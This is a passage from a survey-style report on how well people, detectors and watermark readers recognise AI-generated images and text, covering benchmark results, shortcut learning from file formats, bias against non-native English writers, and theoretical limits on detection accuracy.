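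People did poorly as well. In the first round they judged 65% of the everyday images correctly and 55% of those showing war, disasters and similar subjects. After seeing a couple of examples of each kind of image, they reached 73% and 65%. In the second group, 89% said they would choose "AI-generated" when unsure, yet the group had accepted more than half of the fakes as real in the first round. Images from newer generators are probably even harder to identify. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025.

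### Fakes that people shared as real

Most test sets consist of pictures that researchers generated or took from accounts that post AI art. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 600 generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them in support of false claims about news events. It also contains 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers accepted an image as fake only if they had evidence about that particular image, such as its creator's admission or the original photo, and they used no detector to choose the images.

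| | Fakes caught | Real photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Six language models specialised in image forensics (average) | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose models (average) | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (best overall) | 60% | 1.6% |

At the picture desk in the first section, 2% of photos were fake. A flag from a detector with the average rates of the ten image detectors would multiply the odds that a photo was fake by 2.4, raising the chance to only about 5%. A flag from Gemini would multiply the odds by 38, raising the chance to 44%.

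A high score on older benchmarks did not guarantee a high score on this one. Yu and colleagues' own detector, one of the ten tested, averaged 95% on eight earlier benchmarks. Here it caught only 23% of the fakes, so its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fakes and on real photos) was 61%. The team attributes the drop to realistic scenes, small edits and damage from sharing. Older test sets may also have accidental features that make their fakes easy to recognise.

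Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited pictures, and in 17 of these pairs most of the 24 systems accepted both versions as real. One pair came from a fire-safety case in which somebody had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photo, then submitted it as proof that a hazard was gone. None of the systems correctly told those two versions apart.

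Part of the general-purpose models' lead comes from information outside the picture itself. When Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, its explanation included the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. Of the 600 fakes, 126 were screenshots or posts with other material around the picture. Cropping out this material raised the image detectors' catch rate by 5 points and lowered that of the general-purpose models by 13. In 12 of these posts, the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and text describing the claim, and the general-purpose models' catch rate fell by 45 points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure to the images may also have affected the results. A model trained on a fact-check of a famous fake can flag it without detecting any sign of AI generation, and may do worse on a new picture.

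### Commercial tools and the Iran war photos

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports NewsGuard's audit of five detectors in April and May 2026. NewsGuard took 15 authentic images of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters and The Associated Press, and made two edited versions of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. It asked for better lighting and a blurred background in the light edit, and for a change of meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship, in the heavy edit. An image counted as flagged if the detector gave it a score of 50% or more. Each cell below shows how many of 15 images the detector flagged.

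| Tool | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The tools wrongly flagged authentic photos in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%), with individual rates from 0% to 40%. NewsGuard emphasises these false flags, but the tools missed heavy edits more often, in 20 of 75 verdicts (27%). NewsGuard reports Hive's result on heavy edits inconsistently, as both nine identified and 73.33%. Nine of 15 is 60%, and 73.33% would be 11. If 11 is correct, the overall miss rate is 24%, and Hive still ranks fourth.

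Fifteen photos are too few to measure any single tool's error rate precisely. ScamAI wrongly flagged six, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 16% to 68%. Hive wrongly flagged none, but this is weak evidence that its error rate is low, because a tool that wrongly flags 18% of war photos would have a 5% chance of clearing all 15. According to the audit, Hive also rated a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, 96.9% likely to be AI-generated.

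The two tools that cleared every authentic photo also caught the fewest heavy edits. Different thresholds could explain this, but the results on lightly edited images suggest that the companies also disagree about what should be flagged. If any use of AI should be flagged, AI or Not made 3 errors on the 45 images and Sightengine made 21. If only heavy edits should be flagged, Hive made the fewest errors, with 10, and ScamAI made the most, with 23. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images.

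The companies' replies partly confirm this. Dennis Ng, ScamAI's co-founder and one of Ren's co-authors, said that its product treats any image with an AI filter as manipulated because even minor enhancements leave traces. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its base model is meant for fully generated or heavily edited images, and that more advanced versions can flag lighter edits. NewsGuard had used each company's free or cheapest version. Lissmyr's answer explains why Sightengine passed most of the light edits. It explains why Sightengine also passed 10 of 15 pictures with an invented missile strike or a changed flag only if "heavily edited" refers to the share of pixels altered, not to how much the edit changes the picture's meaning. Hive did not reply.

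On the false flags, Ng said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and that ScamAI could adjust its models for particular uses. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, the chief executive of AI or Not, also mentioned low image quality. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, blamed resizing and compression, along with the unusual lighting, high contrast and blur common in pictures from conflict zones. In RRDataset, sending real photos through apps made the average detector slightly less likely to flag them, though commercial tools may react differently. If Baroud is right, ZeroGPT is least reliable on the pictures that people most want to check. ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy and AI or Not 98.9%, but neither figure measures how the product performs on war photography.

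Hive and Sightengine were similarly cautious in another test. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial tools on 79 fakes chosen for difficulty and 21 real photos. Most of the images were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Real photos flagged (of 21) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 | 0.89 |
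| TruthScan | 35% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 | 0.70 |

Hive and TruthScan missed about two thirds of the fakes, but they usually scored a fake above a real photo (as measured by AUROC). Many fakes scored below 0.5, the threshold that Deshmukh and colleagues used for every tool. A newsroom with its own set of known fakes and real photos could lower the threshold and catch more fakes. This would help less with Sightengine, whose scores separated fakes from real photos less well. The test included only 21 real photos, too few to show how many more of them a lower threshold would wrongly flag.

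For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans of images, video and audio with over a dozen detectors and chatbots in February 2026. Many of the tools identified a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as AI-generated, but ChatGPT did not. The tools did worse on a picture of an invented seaside port, possibly because some had trained mostly on faces for fraud prevention. Most classified as real a photo of a woman arrested in Minneapolis that the White House had altered and posted, and most also missed the AI edits in the newspaper's own test images.

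Overall, the tools were more accurate on real images than on fakes, which matches NewsGuard's counts but not its headline. Many of the companies told the newspaper that no detector would always be right, and several said they were about to release better models, so a product may have changed by the time a test of it is published.

### Watermark readers that miss their own company's images

A watermark reader has an easier task because it looks for a mark that its own company designed. In July 2026 Meta previewed a reader for images from its generator Muse Image. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, report that Reuters tested the reader on 40 of these images. The reader recognised all 40 originals, but after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, it failed to verify 22 (55%).

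Meta said on its website that the tool could identify its images even after cropping, but it caught 45% of the cropped images. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement on catching none. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that the mark survives common edits but may be removed by heavy cropping. Cutting a picture down to a third is a large change, but people do it when they post one face from a group photo. Cropping does little harm to the accidental traces that other detectors use, so Meta's mark may depend more than those traces on having most of the picture.

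Other readers also miss some AI images. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found that Google's SynthID reader missed a photo of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI. Many detectors also failed on this kind of copy in RRDataset. After new Californian and EU rules took effect in August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 AI companies. Seven appeared to have none, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

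Readers can also wrongly flag real images. Google updated its tool in October 2026 after Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that the tool had flagged five apparently real images.

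## What training data teaches a detector by accident

A detector can do well in one test and badly in the next partly because of its training examples. A trained classifier learns whatever separates the items labelled "human" from those labelled "AI". Its developers hope it will learn the traces that machines leave, but training rewards only correct labels, so it can learn any other difference between the two groups instead. A difference that has nothing to do with who or what made the item is called a shortcut.

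Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photographs, 960 of them JPEG files, and 1,000 generated pictures, all of them PNG files, a format that discards no detail. A network that checks only for traces of JPEG compression labels 1,960 of the 2,000 pictures correctly, or 98%. If the developer sets aside part of the collection for testing, the network also scores about 98% on that part. But if someone saves a generated picture as a JPEG to put it on a website, the network labels it real. It also wrongly flags the work of a photographer who exports her pictures as PNG files.

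Chen, Xi and colleagues point out in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) that shortcuts are often easier for a detector to find than the traces of AI generation. Once a network classifies 98% of its training examples correctly by checking the file format, only the other 2% train it to use anything else.

### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

The clearest case is GenImage, a large public collection that many researchers use to train and compare image detectors. Its photographs come from ImageNet and are JPEG files, most of them saved at quality 96 out of 100. Its fakes come from eight generators and are uncompressed PNG files. The photographs also vary in size, with many around 450 pixels a side, while each generator produces squares of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels a side. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists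 similar mismatches in five other collections, including those of Wang and colleagues and Ojha and colleagues.

To find out whether detectors had learned the file format, Grommelt and colleagues trained standard networks (ResNet-50) on GenImage and then compressed the test images. Even at quality 95, where compression is barely visible, average accuracy was only 54%, because the networks now labelled many of the fakes as real. But compression might have erased the generators' traces, so the researchers also took a network trained on Midjourney's images and tested it on uncompressed portrait photographs, which have no such traces to erase.

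| Format of the portraits | Share correctly labelled real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

All the portraits were real photographs, but the network flagged about one in five of the uncompressed ones and none of the heavily compressed ones. It must therefore have treated compression as a sign of authenticity.

The networks had also learned from differences in image size. ResNet-50 receives every picture shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. A 450-pixel photo loses half its width, while a 256-pixel fake loses only an eighth, and different amounts of shrinking leave different traces. To keep compression from affecting this test, Grommelt and colleagues used networks trained on files with matched compression. The network trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images made most of its mistakes on very small photographs, and the one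 trained on Midjourney's 1,024-pixel images did worse on large ones. The one trained on Stable Diffusion's images, which are about as big as the photographs, showed no clear trend.

They then removed both differences. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and measuring 450 to 550 pixels a side, compressed the fakes to the same quality, and took equal numbers of photographs and fakes from every ImageNet category. This left about 75,000 of 320,000 training images, and they could do it only for the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. Even with less data, average accuracy across all the generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a newer network, Swin-T. Accuracy fell in one case, by about 7 percentage points, when networks trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong. Both generators produce images of the same size, so part of the networks'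 earlier success on Wukong had come from image size.

The networks can't have relied on file format alone. Every fake in GenImage is a PNG, so a network that had learned only "JPEG means real" would have recognised the fakes of all eight generators, but these networks averaged 72%. Matching the compression alone improved transfer to other generators only slightly, and most of the gain came once the sizes matched too. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that a network may have learned to tell real JPEG traces from one generator's imitation of them, because diffusion models trained on JPEG photos reproduce the traces of compression. Learning that distinction is of little use for detecting another generator's images.

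This fix leaves much of the problem unsolved. At quality 60, the networks trained on matched compression reached 55% accuracy, up from 51% but still close to guessing. Files that match in format and size can also differ in other ways. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of pictures from the web, while the photographs used to train the detectors came from ImageNet, so a network might learn the difference in style between the two collections.

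### A test in which compression seemed to help

A skewed image collection can also distort the test results of a detector that never trained on it. Zhou and Wang audited detectors that need no training in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (June 2026), using 800 photographs and 700 fakes from GenImage. One method was modelled on AEROBLADE, which compares a picture with its reconstruction. When they compressed every picture to quality 50, the AUROC of one version of this method rose from 0.740 to 0.762, as though damaging the pictures made the fakes easier to find.

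The photographs had already been JPEG-compressed once and the fakes had not, so another round of compression damaged the photographs less. Zhou and Wang then saved every picture as a JPEG at quality 95 before the test, which halved the improvement from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining improvement came from BigGAN, whose small, enlarged images react oddly to compression.

This is a small effect in one version of one method. Another version, which measured visual difference with a different network, got worse under compression whether or not the formats matched. But matching the formats changed the scores on uncompressed pictures by no more than 0.01, so a researcher could not have told from those scores that the compression results were unreliable.

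### Building fakes out of the photographs

Selecting files that happen to match throws away most of the data and can't ensure that the photographs and the fakes show the same things. The alternative is to make each fake from a photograph. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) did this to train their detector, B-Free, in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 regenerate 51,517 photographs with the same content. They also made versions in which a generated object replaces one in the scene, which brought the total to 309,102 fakes.

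They compared several ways of making the fakes and averaged the results over seven generators and three social networks.

| Fakes in the training set | AUROC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from a text description of each photo | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Each photo passed through an autoencoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Each photo regenerated by Stable Diffusion | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Regenerated photos, plus versions with a replaced object | 0.980 | 92.2% |
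| The same with more varied objects and random alterations | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Training the detector on copies of the photos instead of images generated from text descriptions hardly changed its AUROC but raised its accuracy by about 19 points. The detector trained on images from descriptions already ranked most fakes above most photos, but its scores were in the wrong range for the threshold, much like those of Corvi and colleagues' networks. Training on copies corrected much of this without any rescaling.

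Guillaro and colleagues' training images also improved RINE, a CLIP-based detector. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 83% when they retrained it on those images instead of ProGAN's. They then collected about 1,400 copies of real and fake pictures that had gone viral. B-Free's accuracy on these stayed around 92% many days after a picture was first posted, while most of the other detectors were below 70% after one day.

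All the fakes in B-Free's training data came from one generator, and Guillaro and colleagues expect it to fail on any future generator that works in a completely different way. Chen and colleagues point out that B-Free doesn't match file formats, so it could still use JPEG compression as a shortcut. Its training does include random compression, but according to Grommelt and colleagues, this makes the real and fake images more alike without removing the difference, because a picture that was already a JPEG is then compressed twice and a PNG only once.

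### Matching pixels and frequencies

Chen and colleagues found that a photo and its rebuilt copy can look identical yet differ in fine detail. JPEG compression had removed much of the photos' finest detail, and the autoencoder that made the copies filled in detail that the compressed photos no longer had. SAFE, a detector that relies on high frequencies, flagged 93% of the copies, but its detection rate dropped sharply after a little of the highest-frequency detail was removed. Some of that drop may come from losing genuine traces of generation along with the extra detail. Still, a network trained on such pairs could learn to treat rich detail as a sign of generation, and might then flag a sharp, uncompressed photograph.

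Their remedy, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), makes each training fake in three steps:

1. Pass the photo through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder.
2. Split both versions into frequencies, and replace the rebuilt picture's highest frequencies with those of the photo.
3. Blend the result with the photo, pixel by pixel.

The blending follows the formula

x = r × photo + (1 − r) × rebuilt picture

where r is a random share that changes from picture to picture. If a pixel has the value 100 in the photo and 110 in the rebuilt picture, and r is 0.3, the blended pixel is 107. The network must learn to call the result a fake although it hardly differs from the photo, so the obvious differences can no longer help.

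To isolate the effect, Chen and colleagues trained the same network once on plain reconstructions and once on aligned ones. Alignment raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on a version of GenImage with matched formats. On five newer generators, it raised the share of fakes caught from 84.2% to 94.0%. On Chameleon, a set of pictures from the internet, the gain was similar, but accuracy only rose from 62.8% to 74.3%. Many of Chameleon's real photos have been heavily processed, and Chen and colleagues say such photos remain a weakness. They also found that some ordinary smartphone photos contain traces like those in generated images, probably because the phones enhance pictures with AI. Whichever training pairs are used, someone still has to decide whether such photos count as real.

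Aligned pairs also have a narrower problem. If one process makes all the fakes, the detector mainly learns the traces of that process, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call artifact bias in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. They trained one detector on pictures rebuilt by an autoencoder and another on pictures that a GAN had shrunk and sharpened again. The first did better on images from diffusion models, and the second on images from GANs. Putting both kinds of fake into one training set did not combine these strengths, and the mixed detector was noticeably weaker on several test sets. The researchers attribute this to conflicting training signals, but the signals they measured were mostly unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1 and opposing directions in only 14 of 50 batches. Their solution keeps two separately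 trained detectors and learns how to weigh their evidence.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports that even B-Free and DDA rely heavily on a trace that processing leaves across the whole picture, and often fail to recognise the part that AI generated. Developers can remove only the shortcuts they know about. Li and colleagues argue that detectors then find others, so they add noise during training.

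### Essays by non-native writers

When a text detector learns or measures the wrong thing, its errors may fall mainly on one group of people. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this a public issue with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). In March 2023 they tested seven detectors: OriginalityAI, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, one from the education non-profit Quill, and an open classifier from OpenAI. For non-native writing, they used 91 practice or exam essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, all from a Chinese educational forum and dated 2020 or earlier. For comparison, they used 88 essays by US eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14.

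They also asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the richer vocabulary of a native speaker, and to simplify the vocabulary of the US essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. The table shows the seven detectors' average false positive rate on the original essays and the share they flagged after the change.

| | Original essays | After ChatGPT changed the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays | 61.3% | 11.8% (richer words) |
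| US essays | 5.2% | 56.7% (simpler words) |

The 61.3% figure is from the published version, as reported in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*; the figure in the preprint is 61.22%. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 by all seven. These 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues conclude that the detectors penalised a limited range of expression.

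The TOEFL half of the vocabulary test is stronger evidence than the US half. ChatGPT's rewriting made the US essays partly machine-written, so detectors may have raised some of the new flags because of its edits rather than the simple words. That can't explain the TOEFL result, because ChatGPT edited those essays too and the detectors flagged them far less often than the entirely human originals.

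The comparison between the groups has a different weakness, because the writers differed in more than their first language. The TOEFL essays came from a single website and answer exam questions, which candidates learn to answer according to a pattern. American 13-year-olds write differently from adults preparing for an exam, whatever their native language. Language background therefore can't explain the whole 56-point gap. Liang and colleagues call the work a pilot study with small samples, and note that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Even so, a tool that flags most of a set of human-written exam essays is unfit for marking such essays, whatever the reason.

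### Whether current detectors still show the gap

The best test since then is *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025, PeerJ Computer Science). Pratama tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a website called DetectGPT on 72 abstracts of journal articles from 2021 or earlier. Half were by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half were by authors in countries where most people don't speak English. Both groups wrote for the same nine journals, so genre is far better matched than in the 2023 study.

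| Wrongly flagged, of 36 abstracts each | Native | Non-native |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0 | 0 |
| ZeroGPT | 7 | 5 |
| DetectGPT | 10 | 13 |
| At least one of the three | 16 | 16 |

The tools produced 17 false positives for native authors and 18 for non-native ones. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT performed poorly, but about equally so for both groups. GPTZero, which had flagged TOEFL essays in 2023, made no mistakes here. But with only 36 abstracts, its true error rate for non-native authors could still be as high as 8%. Published researchers also write more fluent English than most people studying for the TOEFL, so the result doesn't carry over to students.

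A gap between native and non-native authors did appear once AI had edited the abstracts. Pratama had ChatGPT and Gemini improve the readability of each one, which produced 72 polished versions per group. GPTZero's scores averaged 44.6% for the non-native group and 30.7% for the native group. It rated 18 of the non-native versions 100% AI, compared with 8 of the native versions. The other two tools showed no significant difference between the groups.

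This is weak evidence of bias in GPTZero, though Pratama interprets it that way. The difference only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.036), and only in one of three tools. The test also treats two versions of the same abstract as independent. The language models may have changed the non-native authors' abstracts more because there was more to improve, in which case the higher scores would be partly correct. GPTZero's scores depended more on which model had polished the abstract, averaging 55.5% after Gemini and 19.8% after ChatGPT.

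Language background made less difference in a study of letters to a dermatology journal, which compared US authors with authors from three Asian countries. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, according to Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), who ran the study, summarise what happened after ChatGPT polished the letters for readability in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*. Detectors then marked 75% to 85% of the letters as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background.

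Du and Koga object to the study's sorting of authors by address, because many researchers at US institutions grew up or trained elsewhere and may not have English as their first language. The same objection applies to Pratama's study. Misclassifying authors usually makes a true difference between groups look smaller, so neither study can rule out a modest gap. Shue and colleagues found that non-native authors' letters from 2024 drew more flags than those from 2020, but some of the 2024 authors had probably used ChatGPT, so some of the extra flags may have been correct.

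In 2023, ChatGPT's help made detectors much less likely to flag non-native essays, but by 2025 the same kind of help made them much more likely to flag scientific writing. The texts and detectors differ, but the change fits the move from measuring perplexity to using classifiers that recognise the style of AI models. It also shifts the risk of being flagged toward writers who use AI to polish their English, and Pratama notes that non-native researchers are far more likely than others to do so. Even a detector that treats identical texts identically will therefore flag non-native researchers more often, and a journal that permits polishing but acts on flags will accuse them more often.

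Pangram's own figures do not settle whether its detector wrongly flags non-native writers more often than others. In *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection*, on Pangram's website, Nicholson (2025) writes that the older studies of non-native writers never tested Pangram, and that Pangram does very well on those studies' benchmarks. The article gives no separate error rate for these writers, only the company's overall rate of 1 in 10,000. An overall rate can hide a gap between groups. If 5% of the writers in a sample were non-native, and Pangram wrongly flagged 1 in 500 of their texts and nobody else's, the overall rate would still be 1 in 10,000. But 1 in 500, or 0.2%, is far below the 61% from 2023. For the most accurate detectors, a large gap on fully human text now seems unlikely.

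### Neurodivergent writers, dialect and race

There are individual cases of detectors falsely flagging autistic and other neurodivergent writers, but hardly any measurements of how often this happens. The formulaic style of Moira Olmsted, the autistic trainee teacher, may well explain why a detector flagged her work. But a single case can't show that detectors falsely flag autistic writers more often than others, since they have also flagged plenty of people without autism. People also make this mistake without software. In 2023 the Purdue Exponent, a student newspaper, reported that a researcher had accused an autistic professor of using AI to write emails because the emails lacked warmth. Comparing the rates would require essays written before ChatGPT by students with a known diagnosis and by their classmates on the same assignments.

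There is even less evidence on dialect. Liang and colleagues compared exam candidates with American pupils, and Pratama sorted authors by country, so neither study shows how often detectors misjudge writing by speakers of, for example, African American English. It isn't clear which way detectors would err. Language models are trained on less writing in most dialects than in standard English, so they should predict it less accurately, and a perplexity detector would then be less likely to mistake it for AI text. A trained classifier could err in either direction, depending on its training examples.

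In 2024, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's use of media, reported survey results in which Black teenagers were about twice as likely as White or Latino teenagers to say that their own writing had been flagged as AI at school. These are self-reports rather than measured error rates, and nobody checked who had written the work or which detector, if any, was involved. If teachers ran Black students' essays through a detector twice as often as other students' essays, the survey would show the same difference even if the detector were equally accurate on everyone's work. Teachers may also have relied on their own suspicions. The survey is a good reason to ask how schools use detectors, but it can't show whether the detectors themselves are biased.

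### Where unequal error comes from

A detector can make more mistakes on one group than on another because of its training data, its method or its threshold. The difference can be unintentional in all three cases, but each cause needs a different fix.

If a trained classifier's human examples include few essays by learners of English, it has little chance to learn that people write this way. Adding examples of the missing kind can fix this, as Pangram's hard-negative mining did for Wikipedia articles. Skewed data may also favour learners. When developers pair each learner's essay with a machine-written version, only the human essays contain grammatical slips, so the classifier may learn to treat slips as a sign of human writing. It would then rarely flag learners, but a few deliberate mistakes would fool it more easily.

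A perplexity detector doesn't learn from labelled examples, so adding essays can't fix it. It penalises plain prose because it measures how predictable text is. To check whether this would affect skilled writers too, Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of 1,574 abstracts accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language were significantly easier to predict (p = 0.035), even when the papers had similar review ratings. A p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, which may have been too small to cause many flags. Fixing this kind of detector requires measuring something else or correcting for how predictable a given kind of writing normally is, as Binoculars is designed to do.

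A single threshold can turn a small difference in average scores into a large difference in error rates. Suppose human essays' scores follow a bell curve for each group, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average of 0.2 for native writers and 0.3 for non-native writers. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags about 1 in 740 essays by native writers and 1 in 44 by non-native writers. The second rate is about 17 times the first because only the highest scores in each group cross the threshold, and a small shift in the average moves many more essays past it.

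Guillaro and colleagues found the same thing with images. A detector could score most fakes from one generator above or below the threshold, depending on which collection of photographs the fakes were modelled on. Among text detectors, the open version of Pangram flagged mixed-language webpages far more often than English ones at the same threshold, and most of OriginalityAI's false flags in Epoch AI's test were on fiction.

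Raising the threshold to 0.6 for non-native writers would cut their false flags to 1 in 740 as well. But if AI essays score 0.7 on average, with the same spread, the detector would then miss 16% of the AI essays these students hand in, compared with 2% for everyone else. The school would also have to decide who counts as a non-native writer, and two students with the same essay could get different verdicts. Raising the threshold for everyone would avoid both problems, but the detector would then miss 16% of all AI essays.

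## What no detector, and no test of one, can show

More varied training examples and better thresholds can remove many of a detector's mistakes, but not all. A person and a chatbot may both write "Thank you for your prompt reply", and nothing in that sentence shows which of them wrote it. The lowest error rate any detector can achieve depends on how much human and AI output overlap, and researchers have worked out the exact relationship. A real detector's error rate is also hard to measure, because testers rarely have enough items whose origin is certain.

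### A ceiling on every detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources are. A set of texts, such as all those that contain the word "notably", may include a larger share of all AI texts than of all human texts, or the reverse. TV is the largest difference between the two shares for any possible set. It is 0 if both sources produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

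Suppose texts come in only three styles. Of human texts, 50% are plain, 30% chatty and 20% formal. Of AI texts, 20% are plain, 30% chatty and 50% formal. The share of formal texts differs by 0.3 between the two groups, and no other style or combination of styles differs by more, so TV is 0.3. A detector that flags every formal text catches 50% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones.

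The texts that a detector flags always form such a set. With c for the share of AI texts it catches and f for its false positive rate, it follows that

c ≤ f + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is the area under the curve of c plotted against f. A perfect detector has an area of 1. The inequality cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the graph, with two sides of length 1 − TV, which leaves

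AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The limit applies to every detector, but it doesn't predict that detection will fail, because it doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better language models imitate people more closely, which makes TV smaller. They acknowledge that estimating the true TV between human and AI text is extremely hard, and offer two indirect checks. In an artificial language with three-word texts, larger networks came closer to the source they were copying. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the larger models came closer to ordinary web text, at least after the researchers merged the whole vocabulary into five groups of words.

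This is weak evidence for a forecast about chatbots, because merging words hides differences between the sources and GPT-2 was trained only to imitate text. Companies train chatbots further to give helpful answers, which can make their style less like ordinary human writing even as they become more capable.

### More text from the same source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a checker often has more than one sample. Someone who suspects a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts, and small differences add up.

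Suppose 55% of a chatbot's sentences contain a comma, compared with 45% of a person's, and that this is the only difference between them. TV for a single sentence is then 0.1. A detector that flags a text when more than half of its sentences contain a comma makes these errors on each kind of text, if the sentences are independent:

| Sentences | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| about 100 | 16% |
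| about 400 | 2% |
| about 1,000 | under 0.1% |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as much text. As long as TV is above zero, enough samples will make detection reliable. They also cover sentences that depend on one another, as those on the same topic do. Such sentences require more samples because each new one partly repeats information from the earlier ones.

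In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores followed bell curves, a second passage would raise it to only about 0.81. Some passages may have appeared in both the training and test pairs, which would inflate the result.

The two results are compatible because Chakraborty and colleagues use the same formula for AUROC but apply it to a whole collection of texts, which has a higher TV than any one text in it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the first result pessimistic because it leaves out the length and number of texts. Both results assume that human and AI writing are two fixed sources and that the ideal detector knows both perfectly. Chakraborty and colleagues' result also requires every sample to come from the same source, so it helps less with an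 essay in which the student wrote some paragraphs and a chatbot wrote the others.

### What current accuracy implies about the gap

The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches a share c of AI texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, TV is at least c − f. In the June 2026 test by Epoch AI, Pangram separated human passages from plainly prompted AI ones without error, so TV for such passages, which were about 500 words long, is probably close to 1. For passages that imitated an author, TV is probably at least about 0.9, and for the scientific ones among them it is probably at least about 0.75. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's AUROC was 1 or very close to it on medium and long texts, and an AUROC of 0.999 is possible only if TV is above 0.95.

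Three years of better models have therefore not closed the gap for texts of a few hundred words, at least when the user gives the model a simple prompt. But these estimates apply only to similar texts. Any difference between the two groups raises TV, including accidental differences that detectors use as shortcuts.

A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because another detector may do better, as EditLens did on the AI-polished texts that Binoculars nearly always missed.

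The amount of text a detector needs also depends on its method. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), detection performance mostly levelled off after 20 to 30 tokens of news or fiction. Factual passages took 50 to 100 tokens, because people and models tend to state facts in similar words. But that detector had access to the model that wrote the AI texts.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested predictability methods without this advantage. At 200 tokens and a false positive rate of about 5%, Binoculars caught 59% of AI texts and plain log-likelihood caught 36%. They also give a formula for the length a detector needs. For a 5% false positive rate and an 80% catch rate, it is

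length needed = current length × ((1.645 × human spread + 0.842 × AI spread) / gap between averages)²

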